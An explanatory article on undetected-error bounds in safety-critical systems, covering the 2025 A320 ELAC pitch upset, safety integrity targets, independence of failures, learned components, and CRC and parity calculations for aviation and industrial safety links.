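# Error-detection bounds for redundant safety-critical systems with learned components

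## What is an undetected error, and how rare must it be?

Error detection in safety-critical systems means catching wrong values before a machine acts on them. Aircraft flight controls, railway signals and factory emergency stops depend on it. Designers add check codes to messages, run several computers side by side and compare the answers, and then calculate how often a wrong value will still get through. The result is a bound, an upper limit on a rate, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Engineers developed these calculations for wires, processors and hand-written programs. Some newer systems also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, and bounds are much harder to obtain for them.

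### The A320 upset of October 2025

On 30 October 2025 JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched nose-down at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather. It lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These facts come from the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced by the independent archive NTSB Reports (2025). A notice from the French investigation bureau (BEA), *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and likely occurred during a switchover between the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control pitch and roll.

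Four weeks later, on 28 November, the EU's aviation safety agency issued *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (EASA, 2025), which required operators to replace or modify every affected ELAC before the next flight. EASA warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits. Airbus (2025) estimated that around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still awaited the change. For most of the affected aircraft, the fix was to go back to the previous software standard. The equivalent US directive, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), estimated three hours of labour per aircraft.

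The cause is less certain than the remedy. In its first statement, Airbus (2025) warned that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". A high-energy particle passing through a chip can flip a stored bit, which engineers call a single event upset. But researchers in the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025) found the word "intense" puzzling, since radiation at that altitude was normal on 30 October. The Belgian solar data centre (SIDC) likewise found no solar proton event in progress and considered a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more plausible (*Single Event Upset*). According to SIDC, Airbus had tested many scenarios on a simulator with real aircraft computers and ruled out everything except a radiation upset.

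Neither the NTSB's report nor EASA's directive mentions radiation. The NTSB names a concern with the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. EASA names a malfunction of the computer, and kept that wording when it replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026). With the investigation still open in May 2026, the software engineer Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, could only guess that the new software had added a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that lacked enough protection of its own against flipped bits. The manufacturer's explanation, corrupted data, is credible, but the investigators have not yet confirmed it.

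### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers keep three words apart here. A fault is the cause of trouble, such as a flipped bit or a mistake in a program. An error is the wrong value that the fault produces. A failure happens when the wrong value gets out and the equipment stops doing its job. If Airbus is right about Flight 1230, the flipped bit was the fault, the wrong number inside the ELAC was the error, and the nose-down movement was the failure. Many faults never get that far, because a bit can flip in a memory cell that no program reads again. (Aviation rules sometimes use "error" differently. FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982), an early guidance document, defines it as a mistake in specification, design, production, maintenance or operation. Here it always means a wrong value.)

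The failure of one part can be a fault for the next. On Qantas Flight 72 in October 2008, one of an Airbus A330's three air data units sent out false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart made the flight control computers react as if the aircraft were stalling and push the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. SIDC, quoting the Australian investigators, attributes the event to a design limitation in the flight control software combined with a failure in the air data unit. The investigators thought a particle strike was extremely unlikely to be the cause.

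An undetected error is a wrong output that every check accepts, so the system acts on it. If at least one check rejects the wrong output, the error is detected. Daniels gives an example of a detected error from the Airbus A380, whose landing gear software kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted. When a particle corrupted one copy, the program detected the mismatch, restored the value from the other two and added one to a counter, and nothing moved that should not have. On Flight 1230 the elevator did move, so the system acted on a wrong output for at least a few seconds. JetBlue's service report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, also lists a pitch fault message for the second ELAC, so some check did respond. It is unclear from the published accounts whether it responded before or after the elevator moved.

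How a system should respond to a detected error depends on whether it has a safe state to enter. A railway signal can turn red and a factory press can stop, so such systems are called fail-safe. An airliner in flight cannot stop, so its flight controls must be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault. Aviation also uses "fail-safe" in a broader sense. The "fail-safe design concept" in FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) requires that no single failure prevent continued safe flight and landing, which for flight controls is nearly the same as fail-operational behaviour.

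The distinction between integrity and availability matters because checks that improve one can reduce the other. Integrity means never acting on wrong data. Availability means having the function when it is needed, which requires not discarding good data. Suppose two computers each give a wrong output once in 10,000 hours, and the pair shuts itself down whenever they disagree. Wrong data now gets through only when both are wrong in the same way at the same time, which is a large gain in integrity. But an error in either computer can trigger a shutdown, so the function is lost about twice in 10,000 hours, whereas a single computer would have given one wrong output. A press operator can tolerate these shutdowns but a pilot cannot, which is one reason aircraft carry enough computers to outvote a faulty one and keep operating.

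The same trade-off exists within a single check. Two healthy computers that read slightly different sensors will produce slightly different commands, so the comparison needs a tolerance. Widening the tolerance lets more real errors go undetected, while narrowing it eventually makes the check reject healthy computers.

### The basic relation

Let the *miss probability* of a check be the probability that it accepts an output, given that the output is wrong. Its *coverage* is the fraction of wrong outputs that it catches, so the miss probability is one minus the coverage. Then

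$$\text{rate of undetected errors} = \text{rate of wrong outputs} \times \text{miss probability}.$$

Suppose a computer gives one wrong output in 10,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and a check has a coverage of 99.9%, so it misses a wrong output with probability 10⁻³. The rate of undetected errors is the product, 10⁻⁷ per hour. In ten million hours of operation, the computer gives a thousand wrong outputs, the check catches 999 of them, and the system acts on one. To reach 10⁻⁹ per hour, the designer can raise the coverage to 99.999%, build a computer that gives wrong outputs a hundred times less often, or combine smaller improvements in both.

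The relation holds exactly, whatever causes the wrong outputs, because the miss probability is already conditional on the output being wrong. But a miss probability measured on one kind of error may not apply to another. Airliners typically use memory that corrects flipped bits, but as Daniels points out, this does not protect bits in the processor's registers and cache. A coverage figure from the main memory therefore does not apply to them.

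The rate of wrong outputs can change too. On 11 November 2025, twelve days after the JetBlue flight, a solar eruption briefly raised radiation at cruising altitude to almost ten times its normal level, according to the University of Surrey. SIDC quotes an estimate of about 60 memory errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak. If wrong outputs became ten times as frequent and the check still missed the same fraction of them, the system in the example would go from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ undetected errors per hour until the storm passed.

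### The targets

Civil aviation limits the probability of each failure condition, which is one particular way for the aircraft's systems to go wrong. European rules for large aeroplanes require a catastrophic failure condition to have an average probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, according to the training company Sassofia (2024). Regulators call such an event "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type (Sassofia, 2024, in a second article).

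To get the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the International Federation of Airworthiness starts from an objective of less than one accident per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, for all systems together. It assumes that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and dividing the objective among them gives 10⁻⁹ for each. If 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 300 million hours, and a condition exactly at the limit would be expected to occur 0.3 times. A hundred such conditions would together be expected to occur 30 times, so the risk for the whole aircraft is higher than the limit on each condition.

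Service experience can rarely confirm so small a rate. Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025) describes the Qantas upset as the only one of its kind in over 28 million flight hours. That is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, some 36 times the limit for catastrophic failures. The comparison is rough because the aircraft landed and a single event gives a very loose estimate, but one unexpected event can use up the allowance of a large fleet.

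The international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions, such as stopping a machine when someone opens its guard, into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each covering a range of failure rates or probabilities. For functions that run continuously or must act more than once a year, the measure is dangerous failures per hour. For functions that act more rarely, it is the probability of failing on a demand, meaning when the function must act. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, lists both scales.

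| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper edge of the hourly band | Probability of failure per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | one in 100,000 hours | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | one in 1 million hours | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | one in 10 million hours | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | one in 100 million hours | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

Schneider Electric defines a dangerous failure as one in which the system fails in a hazardous manner and cannot carry out its safety function. The limit on the rate of dangerous failures covers the whole chain from sensor to motor, so the rates of the parts are added together. For example, a sensor at 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, a controller at 10⁻⁸ and a switch at 5 × 10⁻⁸ total 8 × 10⁻⁸, which is just within the SIL 3 limit. Undetected errors on the data link between them must fit within the remainder.

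### Independence

No single computer comes near a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and aviation rules do not let a designer argue that one might. Under the European guidance, as Sassofia describes it, designers must assume that any single element can fail during a flight, however improbable the failure. The FAA's 1988 circular extends the assumption to further failures in the same flight, unless their combination with the first is extremely improbable. So the argument for safety usually depends on how likely two or more things are to fail together.

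Two events are independent when the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of the other. Only then is the probability of both the product of their separate probabilities. If two computers each fail in a given hour with probability 10⁻⁵, and independently, both fail in that hour with probability 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the limit. In general, the probability of both events is the probability of the first times the probability of the second *given that the first has happened*. Suppose that one in a hundred of a computer's failures has a shared cause, such as a power supply or a mistake in a program that both computers run, and that this cause makes both fail. The second factor is then about 10⁻², so both fail with probability about 10⁻⁷, a thousand times the figure for independent failures. If we don't know how the failures are linked, we can only say that the probability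 of both failing is at most 10⁻⁵, the probability that one fails. Testing each computer alone would give the same results in all three cases.

### What changes with a learned component

A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. A neural network has a large set of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts until the network's answers match a collection of examples. A network that detects obstacles learns from labelled images, and engineers cannot check its answers against a complete rule for what an obstacle looks like, because nobody has written one.

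The system's outputs can be wrong in two ways. In a corrupted output, the value differs from what the system computed or should have computed. For example, the network reports an obstacle at 40 metres, but a bit flips on the way to the brakes and 400 arrives. Outputs computed from stored weights with a flipped bit are also corrupted, even though they may look normal. In a valid but wrong output, the hardware works, the network runs as trained and the message arrives intact, but it reads "no obstacle" when a person is standing on the track. Conventional programs can also produce valid but wrong outputs if their design is faulty, but a learned component is expected to produce them at some rate in ordinary operation.

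The two kinds need separate terms in the basic relation:

$$u = w_c\,m_c + w_v\,m_v$$

Here *u* is the rate of undetected errors, *w* is the rate of wrong outputs, and *m* is the probability that a wrong output is missed. The subscript *c* marks corrupted outputs and *v* marks valid but wrong ones. An error-detecting code on the link can make *m_c* extremely small, but it has no effect on *m_v*, because the sender computes the check bits from the wrong message "no obstacle" and those bits match it. If the code is the system's only check, *m_v* equals 1. A second identical copy of the network, given the same image, would produce the same wrong answer, so comparing the two would not detect the error.

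Suppose corruption occurs once in 10,000 hours and the code misses one case in a million, while the network gives a valid but wrong answer once in 100 hours. Undetected corruption then contributes 10⁻¹⁰ errors per hour, and the network's mistakes contribute 10⁻². Making the code a thousand times stronger would barely change the total. A monitor, a separate component that checks the network's answers and can reject them, would reduce the total to 10⁻⁴ per hour if it caught 99% of the mistakes. That would still be 100,000 times aviation's limit if every remaining mistake were catastrophic. Many would not be, since the next image may correct the answer within a fraction of a second, but estimating how many is a separate problem that doesn't depend on the strength of the code.

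## How does an error-detecting code limit what slips through?

Engineers can calculate the miss probability for corrupted messages, *m_c*, from first principles because they choose the code and can count the corruptions it misses. To turn that count into a probability, they need a model of the noise. The usual choice is the independent bit-flip model, in which each bit flips with the same small probability *p*, the bit error rate, independently of the others. The arithmetic below assumes this model, though real hardware may not follow it.

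### One parity bit

Suppose a sender wants to transmit the 8 data bits 10110000, which contain three ones. The sender adds a ninth bit, the parity bit, to make the total number of ones even, and transmits 101100001. The added bit is a check bit, and the data and check bits together form a codeword. Of the 512 possible strings of nine bits, only the 256 with an even number of ones are codewords, and the receiver rejects the rest.

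A single flip makes the number of ones odd, so the receiver always catches it, and the same goes for any odd number of flips. Two flips make the number even again and the receiver accepts the word. At least one of the two must have hit a data bit, so the data are wrong. Nine bits contain 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs. If *p* is 10⁻³, any particular pair flips with probability 10⁻⁶, and the chance of an undetected error is about 36 × 10⁻⁶ = 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per message. (The other seven bits must stay intact, which lowers the figure by less than 1%, and four flips add only about 10⁻¹⁰.)

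The miss probability is the fraction of corrupted messages that go undetected, whereas 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ is the fraction of all messages. About 0.9% of the nine-bit messages have at least one flipped bit, so the miss probability is 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ divided by 9 × 10⁻³, or 0.4%, and the coverage is 99.6%. On a noisier link with *p* = 10⁻², the coverage of the same parity bit falls to about 96%, because a larger share of the corrupted messages have two flips. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without the error rate.

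### Hamming distance

The Hamming distance of a code, written *d*, is the smallest number of bit flips that turns one valid codeword into another. For the parity code it is 2. Flipping fewer than *d* bits cannot produce another codeword, so the receiver detects every pattern of up to *d* − 1 flips. This guarantee does not depend on how likely the pattern is or what caused it.

Distance matters most on quiet links, where a few flips are far more likely than many. *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms to Ensure Critical Data* (Koopman, Driscoll and Hall, 2015), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, estimates that each extra unit of distance reduces undetected errors by a factor of about 1/*p*. This overstates the reduction for long messages because it ignores the number of places where the extra flip can land. In a 1,000-bit message with *p* = 10⁻⁶, five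 flips are about 5,000 times less likely than four, whereas 1/*p* is a million. Choosing a code with more distance is still a large improvement.

### How a CRC works

Most safety-related links use a cyclic redundancy check, or CRC, whose check bits are the remainder of a division. The tutorial in the report by Koopman and colleagues starts with ordinary numbers. Dividing 2,515,691,591 by 251 leaves a remainder of 166, and changing any single digit of the number changes the remainder. Dividing by 100 leaves 91, which depends only on the last two digits, so the divisor has to be one whose remainder depends on every digit.

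A CRC does the same with bits, except that it subtracts without borrowing, so two equal bits give 0 and two different bits give 1 (exclusive or, XOR). For example, if the data is 1101 and the divisor is 1011, the sender first appends three zeros to the data, because a four-bit divisor leaves a three-bit remainder. The sender then writes the divisor under the leftmost remaining 1, subtracts, and repeats.

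```
1101000
1011
0110000
 1011
0011100
  1011
0001010
   1011
0000001
```

The remainder is 001, and the sender transmits 1101001. The receiver divides all seven bits by 1011 and accepts the message if the remainder is zero. If the third bit flips on the way, the receiver gets 1111001, finds a remainder of 110, and rejects the message.

Because the subtraction never borrows, the remainder of a corrupted codeword depends only on which bits flipped, not on the original message. The error pattern has a 1 for each flipped bit and a 0 for every other bit. The receiver misses the error exactly when this pattern is a multiple of the divisor, and therefore a codeword. For example, the pattern 0001011 turns 1101001 into 1100010, which also divides without remainder, so the receiver reads the data as 1100 instead of 1101.

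The same reasoning shows why a CRC catches short bursts. A burst is a group of flips close together, and its length is the span from the first flipped bit to the last. With *r* check bits, the divisor has *r* + 1 bits. A burst of length *r* or less is shorter than the divisor, so it cannot be a multiple of it. Because the divisor ends in a 1, this holds wherever the burst falls in the message. A CRC with three check bits therefore catches every burst of up to three bits. Of the four possible bursts of length four (1001, 1011, 1101 and 1111), it misses only 1011.

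A CRC's full guarantee against burst errors holds only if the bits travel in the order in which the sender computed the CRC. According to Koopman and colleagues, the Firewire standard reverses the order within each byte, so its 32-bit CRC is guaranteed to detect only bursts of up to 25 bits.

A CRC's distance depends on the length of the message as well as on the divisor. The seven-bit code above has a distance of 3, but when the tutorial applies the same divisor to 14 data bits, making a 17-bit codeword, the distance is only 2. Two flips exactly seven or fourteen places apart form a multiple of 1011, so the receiver misses 13 of the 136 possible pairs.

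Designers have sometimes chosen a CRC poorly suited to their message lengths. The European radio data standard DARC uses an 8-bit CRC that is the best available for 8 data bits, but its messages carry 16 to 48 data bits, and at those lengths it misses some double bit flips. Another 8-bit CRC would have caught every double and triple flip. The common 32-bit CRC used in Ethernet has a Hamming distance of 6 for messages of up to 268 data bits, 5 up to 2,974 and 4 up to 91,607. Another 32-bit CRC keeps a distance of 6 up to 16,360 data bits.

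### The formula

The CRC and the parity bit are both linear codes, meaning that the XOR of two codewords is always a codeword. For any linear code, an error goes undetected exactly when the error pattern is a codeword other than all zeros. To find the probability of an undetected error, we add up the probabilities of those patterns:

$$P = \sum_{i=d}^{n} A_i\,p^i\,(1-p)^{n-i}$$

Here *n* is the length of the codeword in bits, and *A_i* is the number of codewords with exactly *i* ones. The factor *pⁱ* is the probability that those *i* bits all flip, and (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ is the probability that none of the remaining bits do. The sum starts at *d* because no codeword other than all zeros has fewer than *d* ones.

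The seven-bit code has 16 codewords. Apart from the all-zero word, seven have three ones, seven have four and one has seven, so

$$P = 7p^3(1-p)^4 + 7p^4(1-p)^3 + p^7.$$

At *p* = 10⁻³ this gives 7 × 10⁻⁹ per message, and nearly all of it comes from the first term.

A code for 1,000-bit messages has far too many codewords to list. In a study for the US Air Force, Wolf, Fredrickson and Viterbi (1989, *Research in Mathematics & Computer Science*) used a standard identity to count over a companion code, the dual, instead. The dual has only 2ʳ words for r check bits, so with 16 check bits a computer can go through all 65,536. They also tried sampling the dual to save time, but for one 24-bit CRC, a sample of two million of the 16.8 million dual codewords missed almost all of the rare ones that make a code bad.

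If the *A_i* are unknown, a designer can assume the worst case, in which the code misses every pattern of *d* or more flips. *Some Inequalities Concerning Binomial Coefficients and the Weight Distribution of Proper Linear Codes* (Wacker and Boercsoek, 2007) shows that *P* is then at most (*np*)ᵈ/*d*!. This crude bound is often good enough. For 1,024 data bits protected by the Ethernet CRC, with *p* = 10⁻⁶, the codeword has 1,056 bits and the distance is 5, so *P* is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷.

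In a simpler 32-bit check, the sender XORs the message in 32-bit blocks and appends the result. This check misses any two flips in the same position of two different blocks, which is 3% of all double flips, and its *P* is 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. It lets through more than a billion times as many errors as the other check, although both use 32 bits.

### The 2⁻ʳ rule

Instead of using the formula, engineers often say that a code with *r* check bits misses one error in 2ʳ, which is one in 65,536 for 16 bits and one in 4.3 billion for 32. The rule assumes a message so badly scrambled that every received bit is random. Exactly one of the 2ʳ possible check fields matches any given data, so a random field matches with probability 2⁻ʳ, however good the code is. The formula gives a similar result at *p* = ½, where all patterns are equally likely. The seven-bit code then misses 15 of the 128 possible patterns,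 or 11.7%, just under 2⁻³ = 12.5%.

For some codes, less noise can mean more undetected errors, so 2⁻ʳ is not the worst case, though many people assume it is. Suppose the sender transmits every byte twice and the receiver compares the copies. This gives eight check bits, and at *p* = ½ the receiver accepts a wrong byte in about 2⁻⁸, or 0.4%, of messages. At *p* = 0.1 it accepts one in 1.9% of messages, almost five times as often, because double flips are common and the scheme misses the one in fifteen that hit the same bit in both copies.

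Shortening a CRC can also push *P* above the 2⁻ʳ limit. Each of the CRCs that Wolf and colleagues studied has a natural length at which *P* never exceeds 2⁻ʳ, but designers usually need shorter messages. Shortening a code cannot reduce its distance, but it can remove most of the harmless codewords and leave the dangerous ones, which have few 1 bits. They tested eleven 24-bit CRCs at lengths up to 4,000 bits and rejected ten, mostly because of their behaviour on short messages. At some lengths and error rates, *P* differed by a factor of about 100 million between the best and the worst. Neither of the two standard 16-bit CRCs, CRC-16 and CRC-CCITT, stayed within the limit at every length.

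One can check the worst of the eleven by hand. If we number the codeword's bits from the right, starting at 0, flips at positions 0, 10, 23 and 28 form a multiple of the code's divisor. This pattern fits in four places in a 32-bit codeword. At *p* = 1/8, these four placements alone cause an undetected error in 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ of messages, about 390 times 2⁻²⁴.

Coding theorists call a code *proper* if *P* never falls as *p* rises from 0 to ½. For a proper code, the scrambled message is the worst case, so 2⁻ʳ is an upper bound at every error rate. Properness has to be established for each code at each length.

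A link that flips one bit in eight delivers almost nothing, and at *p* = 10⁻⁶ even the worst 24-bit CRC above has an undetected-error probability far below 2⁻²⁴. Koopman and colleagues cite a European railway standard, EN 50159-1, that uses 2⁻ʳ alone and ignores distance, and they call this pessimistic. It is pessimistic for a quiet link, but a safety assessor may not be allowed to assume the link is quiet.

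Wacker and Boercsoek report that German inspectors require designers to assume *p* = 10⁻² when the true error rate is unknown. In their example, two devices exchange 100 messages a second, and undetected errors on the link may account for only 1% of the permitted failure rate. The limit for SIL 4 is then about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ per message, nearly a million times below 2⁻³², so the 2⁻ʳ rule alone cannot justify even a 32-bit CRC. With the bound from distance alone, such a CRC can protect 5 data bits. If the designer also knows that the code is proper, the number rises to 24, because a proper code misses only a small share of the patterns with *d* flips, roughly 2⁻ʳ times a factor that grows with the square root of the length.

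### Detecting or correcting

A receiver that detects an error discards the message, which reduces availability. It could instead repair the message by replacing it with the nearest codeword, but this leaves less distance for detecting errors. To correct up to *t* flips and still detect up to *s*, where *s* is at least *t*, a code needs a distance of at least *t* + *s* + 1. A code with a distance of 4 can therefore detect up to three flips, or correct one and detect two.

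Adding a parity bit to the seven-bit code above gives such a code. Each of its eight-bit codewords has four ones, except all zeros and all ones. Two of them are 11010010, which carries the data 1101, and 11000101, which carries 1100. Suppose the sender transmits 11010010 and three bits flip, so that 11000100 arrives. A receiver that only detects errors rejects it. A receiver that corrects single flips changes the last bit, because 11000100 is one flip away from 11000101, and delivers the wrong data without warning.

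In this code every triple flip ends that way, and there are 56 of them. In longer codes with the same distance only some do. The cost is easy to work out at *p* = 10⁻³:

| Use of the eight-bit code | Messages discarded | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Detect only | 8 × 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Correct one flip, detect two | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ |

Correction reduces the number of discarded messages almost 300-fold and increases the number of undetected errors 4,000-fold. The transmitted bits are the same with or without correction, so a link's safety depends on how the receiver uses the code as well as on the code itself.

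Radio links need error correction because too many messages arrive damaged, and a common design adds a CRC to check the corrected result. This works well for long messages. In *Undetected Error Probability in the Short Blocklength Regime*, Sauter, Kislal and colleagues (2025) examined the short messages that industrial automation and remote control need. They distinguish the total error probability, which counts every message that fails to arrive correctly, from the undetected error probability, which counts only messages that the receiver accepts with wrong content. They prove that with Δ extra check bits, there are codes whose limit on the undetected error probability is 2^(−Δ) times the limit on the total error probability.

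The extra check bits leave less room for the redundancy that corrects errors, so the total error probability rises. The targets were a total error probability of 10⁻³ and an undetected error probability of 10⁻⁵, a ratio of 100, which takes seven check bits. Seven bits are 11% of a 64-bit block but less than 0.2% of a 4,096-bit block.

The alternative is to add no check bits and have the receiver compute its confidence in the decoded message. Under a rule that the information theorist David Forney proved optimal, the receiver accepts the most likely message only if it is sufficiently more likely than all the others combined. Sauter and colleagues simulated both methods with polar codes, a family of error-correcting codes used in 5G. With ordinary random noise, the confidence test met both targets with a weaker signal than the CRC at short block lengths, but this advantage disappeared as blocks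 grew longer. The CRC did better when the receiver had only an imperfect estimate of the channel. This makes sense, because the receiver computes its confidence from a model of the noise, so errors in the model can make that confidence wrong, while a CRC check doesn't use a noise model.

Check bits also catch fewer errors when they are used both to choose a message and to test it. Decoders for polar codes often keep a list of candidate messages and use the CRC to choose among them. If the list holds eight wrong candidates and the CRC has six bits, each candidate passes with probability 1/64, and the chance that at least one passes is about 12%. The simulations therefore included versions that reserved some of the check bits for the final test.

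An undetected error probability of 10⁻⁵ is far too high for a safety function. At ten messages a second, it allows about one undetected error every three hours, so a safety function using such a link needs its own additional code around the data. The designer of that code cannot simply put the radio's bit error rate into the formula for *P*, because the formula assumes independent bit flips. As Wolf and colleagues warn, a decoder that corrects wrongly leaves its errors in bursts.

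## When does a code's guarantee hold in a real system?

The formula for *P* gives undetected errors per message, but an aircraft designer needs a rate per flight hour that accounts for a real cable and for checking hardware that can itself fail. Koopman and colleagues show how to convert one to the other, using a fictitious autopilot as an example.

### An autopilot link

A control panel sends altitude changes to the autopilot computers in 64-byte messages, 20 times a second. Only 4 of the 512 bits carry the change. Because each message carries a change and not the new altitude itself, one wrong message leaves the autopilot holding a wrong altitude from then on, which could lead to a midair collision. The limit is therefore 10⁻⁹ undetected errors per flight hour. (Pilots have to monitor their altitude anyway, but the example ignores this to make the function more critical.)

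Suppose the bit error rate measured in tests is 10⁻⁸. A message then has at least one flipped bit with probability 5.12 × 10⁻⁶. The panel sends 72,000 messages an hour, so an average of 0.37 corrupted messages arrive each hour, and the probability of at least one in an hour is 0.31.

A 16-bit check that misses a random one in 65,536 corrupted messages leaves 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ undetected errors per hour, thousands of times the limit. A 32-bit check leaves 8.6 × 10⁻¹¹, which is within the limit. Koopman and colleagues give 8.79 × 10⁻¹¹ because of a rounding error. Double-precision numbers just below 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, which is too coarse for accurately subtracting the per-message probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ from 1.

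A 10-bit CRC does far better with fewer check bits. The one in the example has a distance of 3 at this length, so it catches every single and double flip. It misses 23,126 of the possible triple flips in its 522-bit codeword. Each triple has a probability of 10⁻²⁴, so the rate of undetected triple flips is 23,126 × 10⁻²⁴ × 72,000, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ per hour.

Koopman and colleagues give 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is six times lower. They appear to have divided 23,126 by 522 × 521 × 520, which counts every set of three bits six times, once for each order. There are 23,570,040 distinct sets, so the CRC misses one in 1,019 of them, close to the one in 1,024 expected from ten check bits. Their conclusion still holds, because the corrected rate is 600,000 times below the limit.

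Double flips occur on this link about 10⁻⁶ times per hour and triple flips about 1.7 × 10⁻¹² times, so a code that catches all double flips meets the limit even if it misses every triple flip. As a shortcut, Koopman and colleagues recommend finding the number of flips that occurs less often than the limit allows and choosing a code with that distance.

The result depends heavily on the bit error rate. If the rate rose a hundredfold, to 10⁻⁶, triple flips would become a million times more frequent, and the CRC would miss 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ errors per hour, above the limit. A bit error rate taken from a network standard is only a requirement, and the cable in the aircraft may not meet it. Koopman and colleagues therefore want tests with the system's own receivers, in the worst environment and with the bit patterns that are hardest to receive.

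Cables and connectors also age, and counting detected errors is an easy way to notice. This receiver should reject about one message every 2.7 hours. If it starts rejecting several an hour, the system should stop relying on the link.

### When the checker fails

The calculation so far assumes that the receiver performs the check. Suppose the checking hardware breaks at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour and then accepts everything. If a test before every three-hour flight shows that it works, the chance that it breaks during the flight is 3 × 10⁻⁷. The chance that an error hits one of the 4 critical bits in a given hour is 2.9 × 10⁻³. The product is 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, just within the limit. This is about 500,000 times the rate of errors that the CRC misses, so a stronger code would make almost no difference.

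The figure exceeds the 10⁻⁹ limit if the flight lasts more than three and a half hours. It also counts only errors in the 4 critical bits, although Koopman and colleagues advise elsewhere that designers should treat the whole message as critical if any bit is. Counting errors in the whole message would raise the figure to about 9 × 10⁻⁸, some 90 times the limit.

The argument fails if the checker is never tested. After 60,000 flight hours, the probability that the checker had failed would be 0.6%, and the rate of undetected errors in the critical bits would be about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

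Nobody can feed a checker every possible error pattern, so a useful test has to exercise its internal parts and their connections. Most commercial chips don't allow this. Koopman and colleagues conclude that designers usually cannot trust the checkers built into such chips and need to add one that they can test. A faulty checker can also reject good messages, which reduces availability.

### Networks that nobody has to trust

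An aircraft designer can measure a cable, but safety messages in a factory may cross switches, radio links and software from several suppliers, in a combination that may change every year. The standard for such messages, IEC 61784-3, therefore uses the black channel approach, in which the designer does not trust the network and puts all the checks in the devices at either end (IEC, 2021). Some designers now use this approach inside a single computer. *Jiao* (2026), a design for robot controllers, treats the memory its programs share as a black channel and adds a CRC, a sequence number and a time stamp to each message.

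The CRC is meant to catch corrupted messages, but an old message that arrives a second time still passes it, as does one delivered to the wrong device. The sequence number, time stamp and connection identifier are meant to catch these errors. *Testbed for Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication Based on IO-Link Wireless and 5G* (Doebbert, Beuster and colleagues, 2022) adds up the rates for corrupted, late and misdirected messages, and for ordinary messages that the receiver mistakes for safety messages. The standard recommends that the total stay below the 1% share that Wacker and Boercsoek assumed, which for SIL 3 is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

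*Communication PFH* (PS-cE, 2023), a forum answer about the PROFINET industrial network, applies the 1% to each logical connection, so a safety function with one connection from sensor to controller and another from controller to motor could use 2%. Equipment makers who correctly implement PROFIsafe, the network's safety protocol, don't need to do their own calculation because the protocol already meets the target.

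A code that is ample for a cable with a measured error rate can be useless on an unknown network. Like the German inspectors, the standard requires designers to assume a bit error rate of 10⁻², a million times the autopilot's, unless they prove a lower one. At that rate, only one in 190 of the autopilot's codewords would arrive intact, and the 10-bit CRC would accept about 60 corrupted messages an hour.

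OPC UA Safety is a safety layer for an open standard that industrial machines use to exchange data. According to the OPC Foundation's *Constraints on the calculation of system characteristics*, its 32-bit CRC misses a corrupted message with a probability of at most 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 1.7 times 2⁻³², whatever the bit error rate. Engineers established this bound by computing the miss probability for every relevant message length and for error rates up to ½. They had to check each length because, at some lengths the protocol does not support, the miss probability is several orders of magnitude higher and peaks below the highest error rate.

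The other factor in the basic relation is the rate of wrong messages, and the receiver enforces a limit on it. OPC Foundation's *PFH and PFD values of a logical safety communication link* sets a minimum time between detected errors. If two errors arrive closer together than that, the receiver switches to safe values until a person acknowledges the fault. Multiplying the highest tolerated rate by 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ gives the bound.

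| Minimum time between errors | Errors tolerated per hour | Undetected errors per hour | Allowed up to | 1% of that level's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 10 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 600 minutes | 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | SIL 4 | 10⁻¹⁰ |

The 60-minute setting would reduce availability. The autopilot link above would shut down roughly every nine hours, because about a third of its errors would follow the previous one within an hour.

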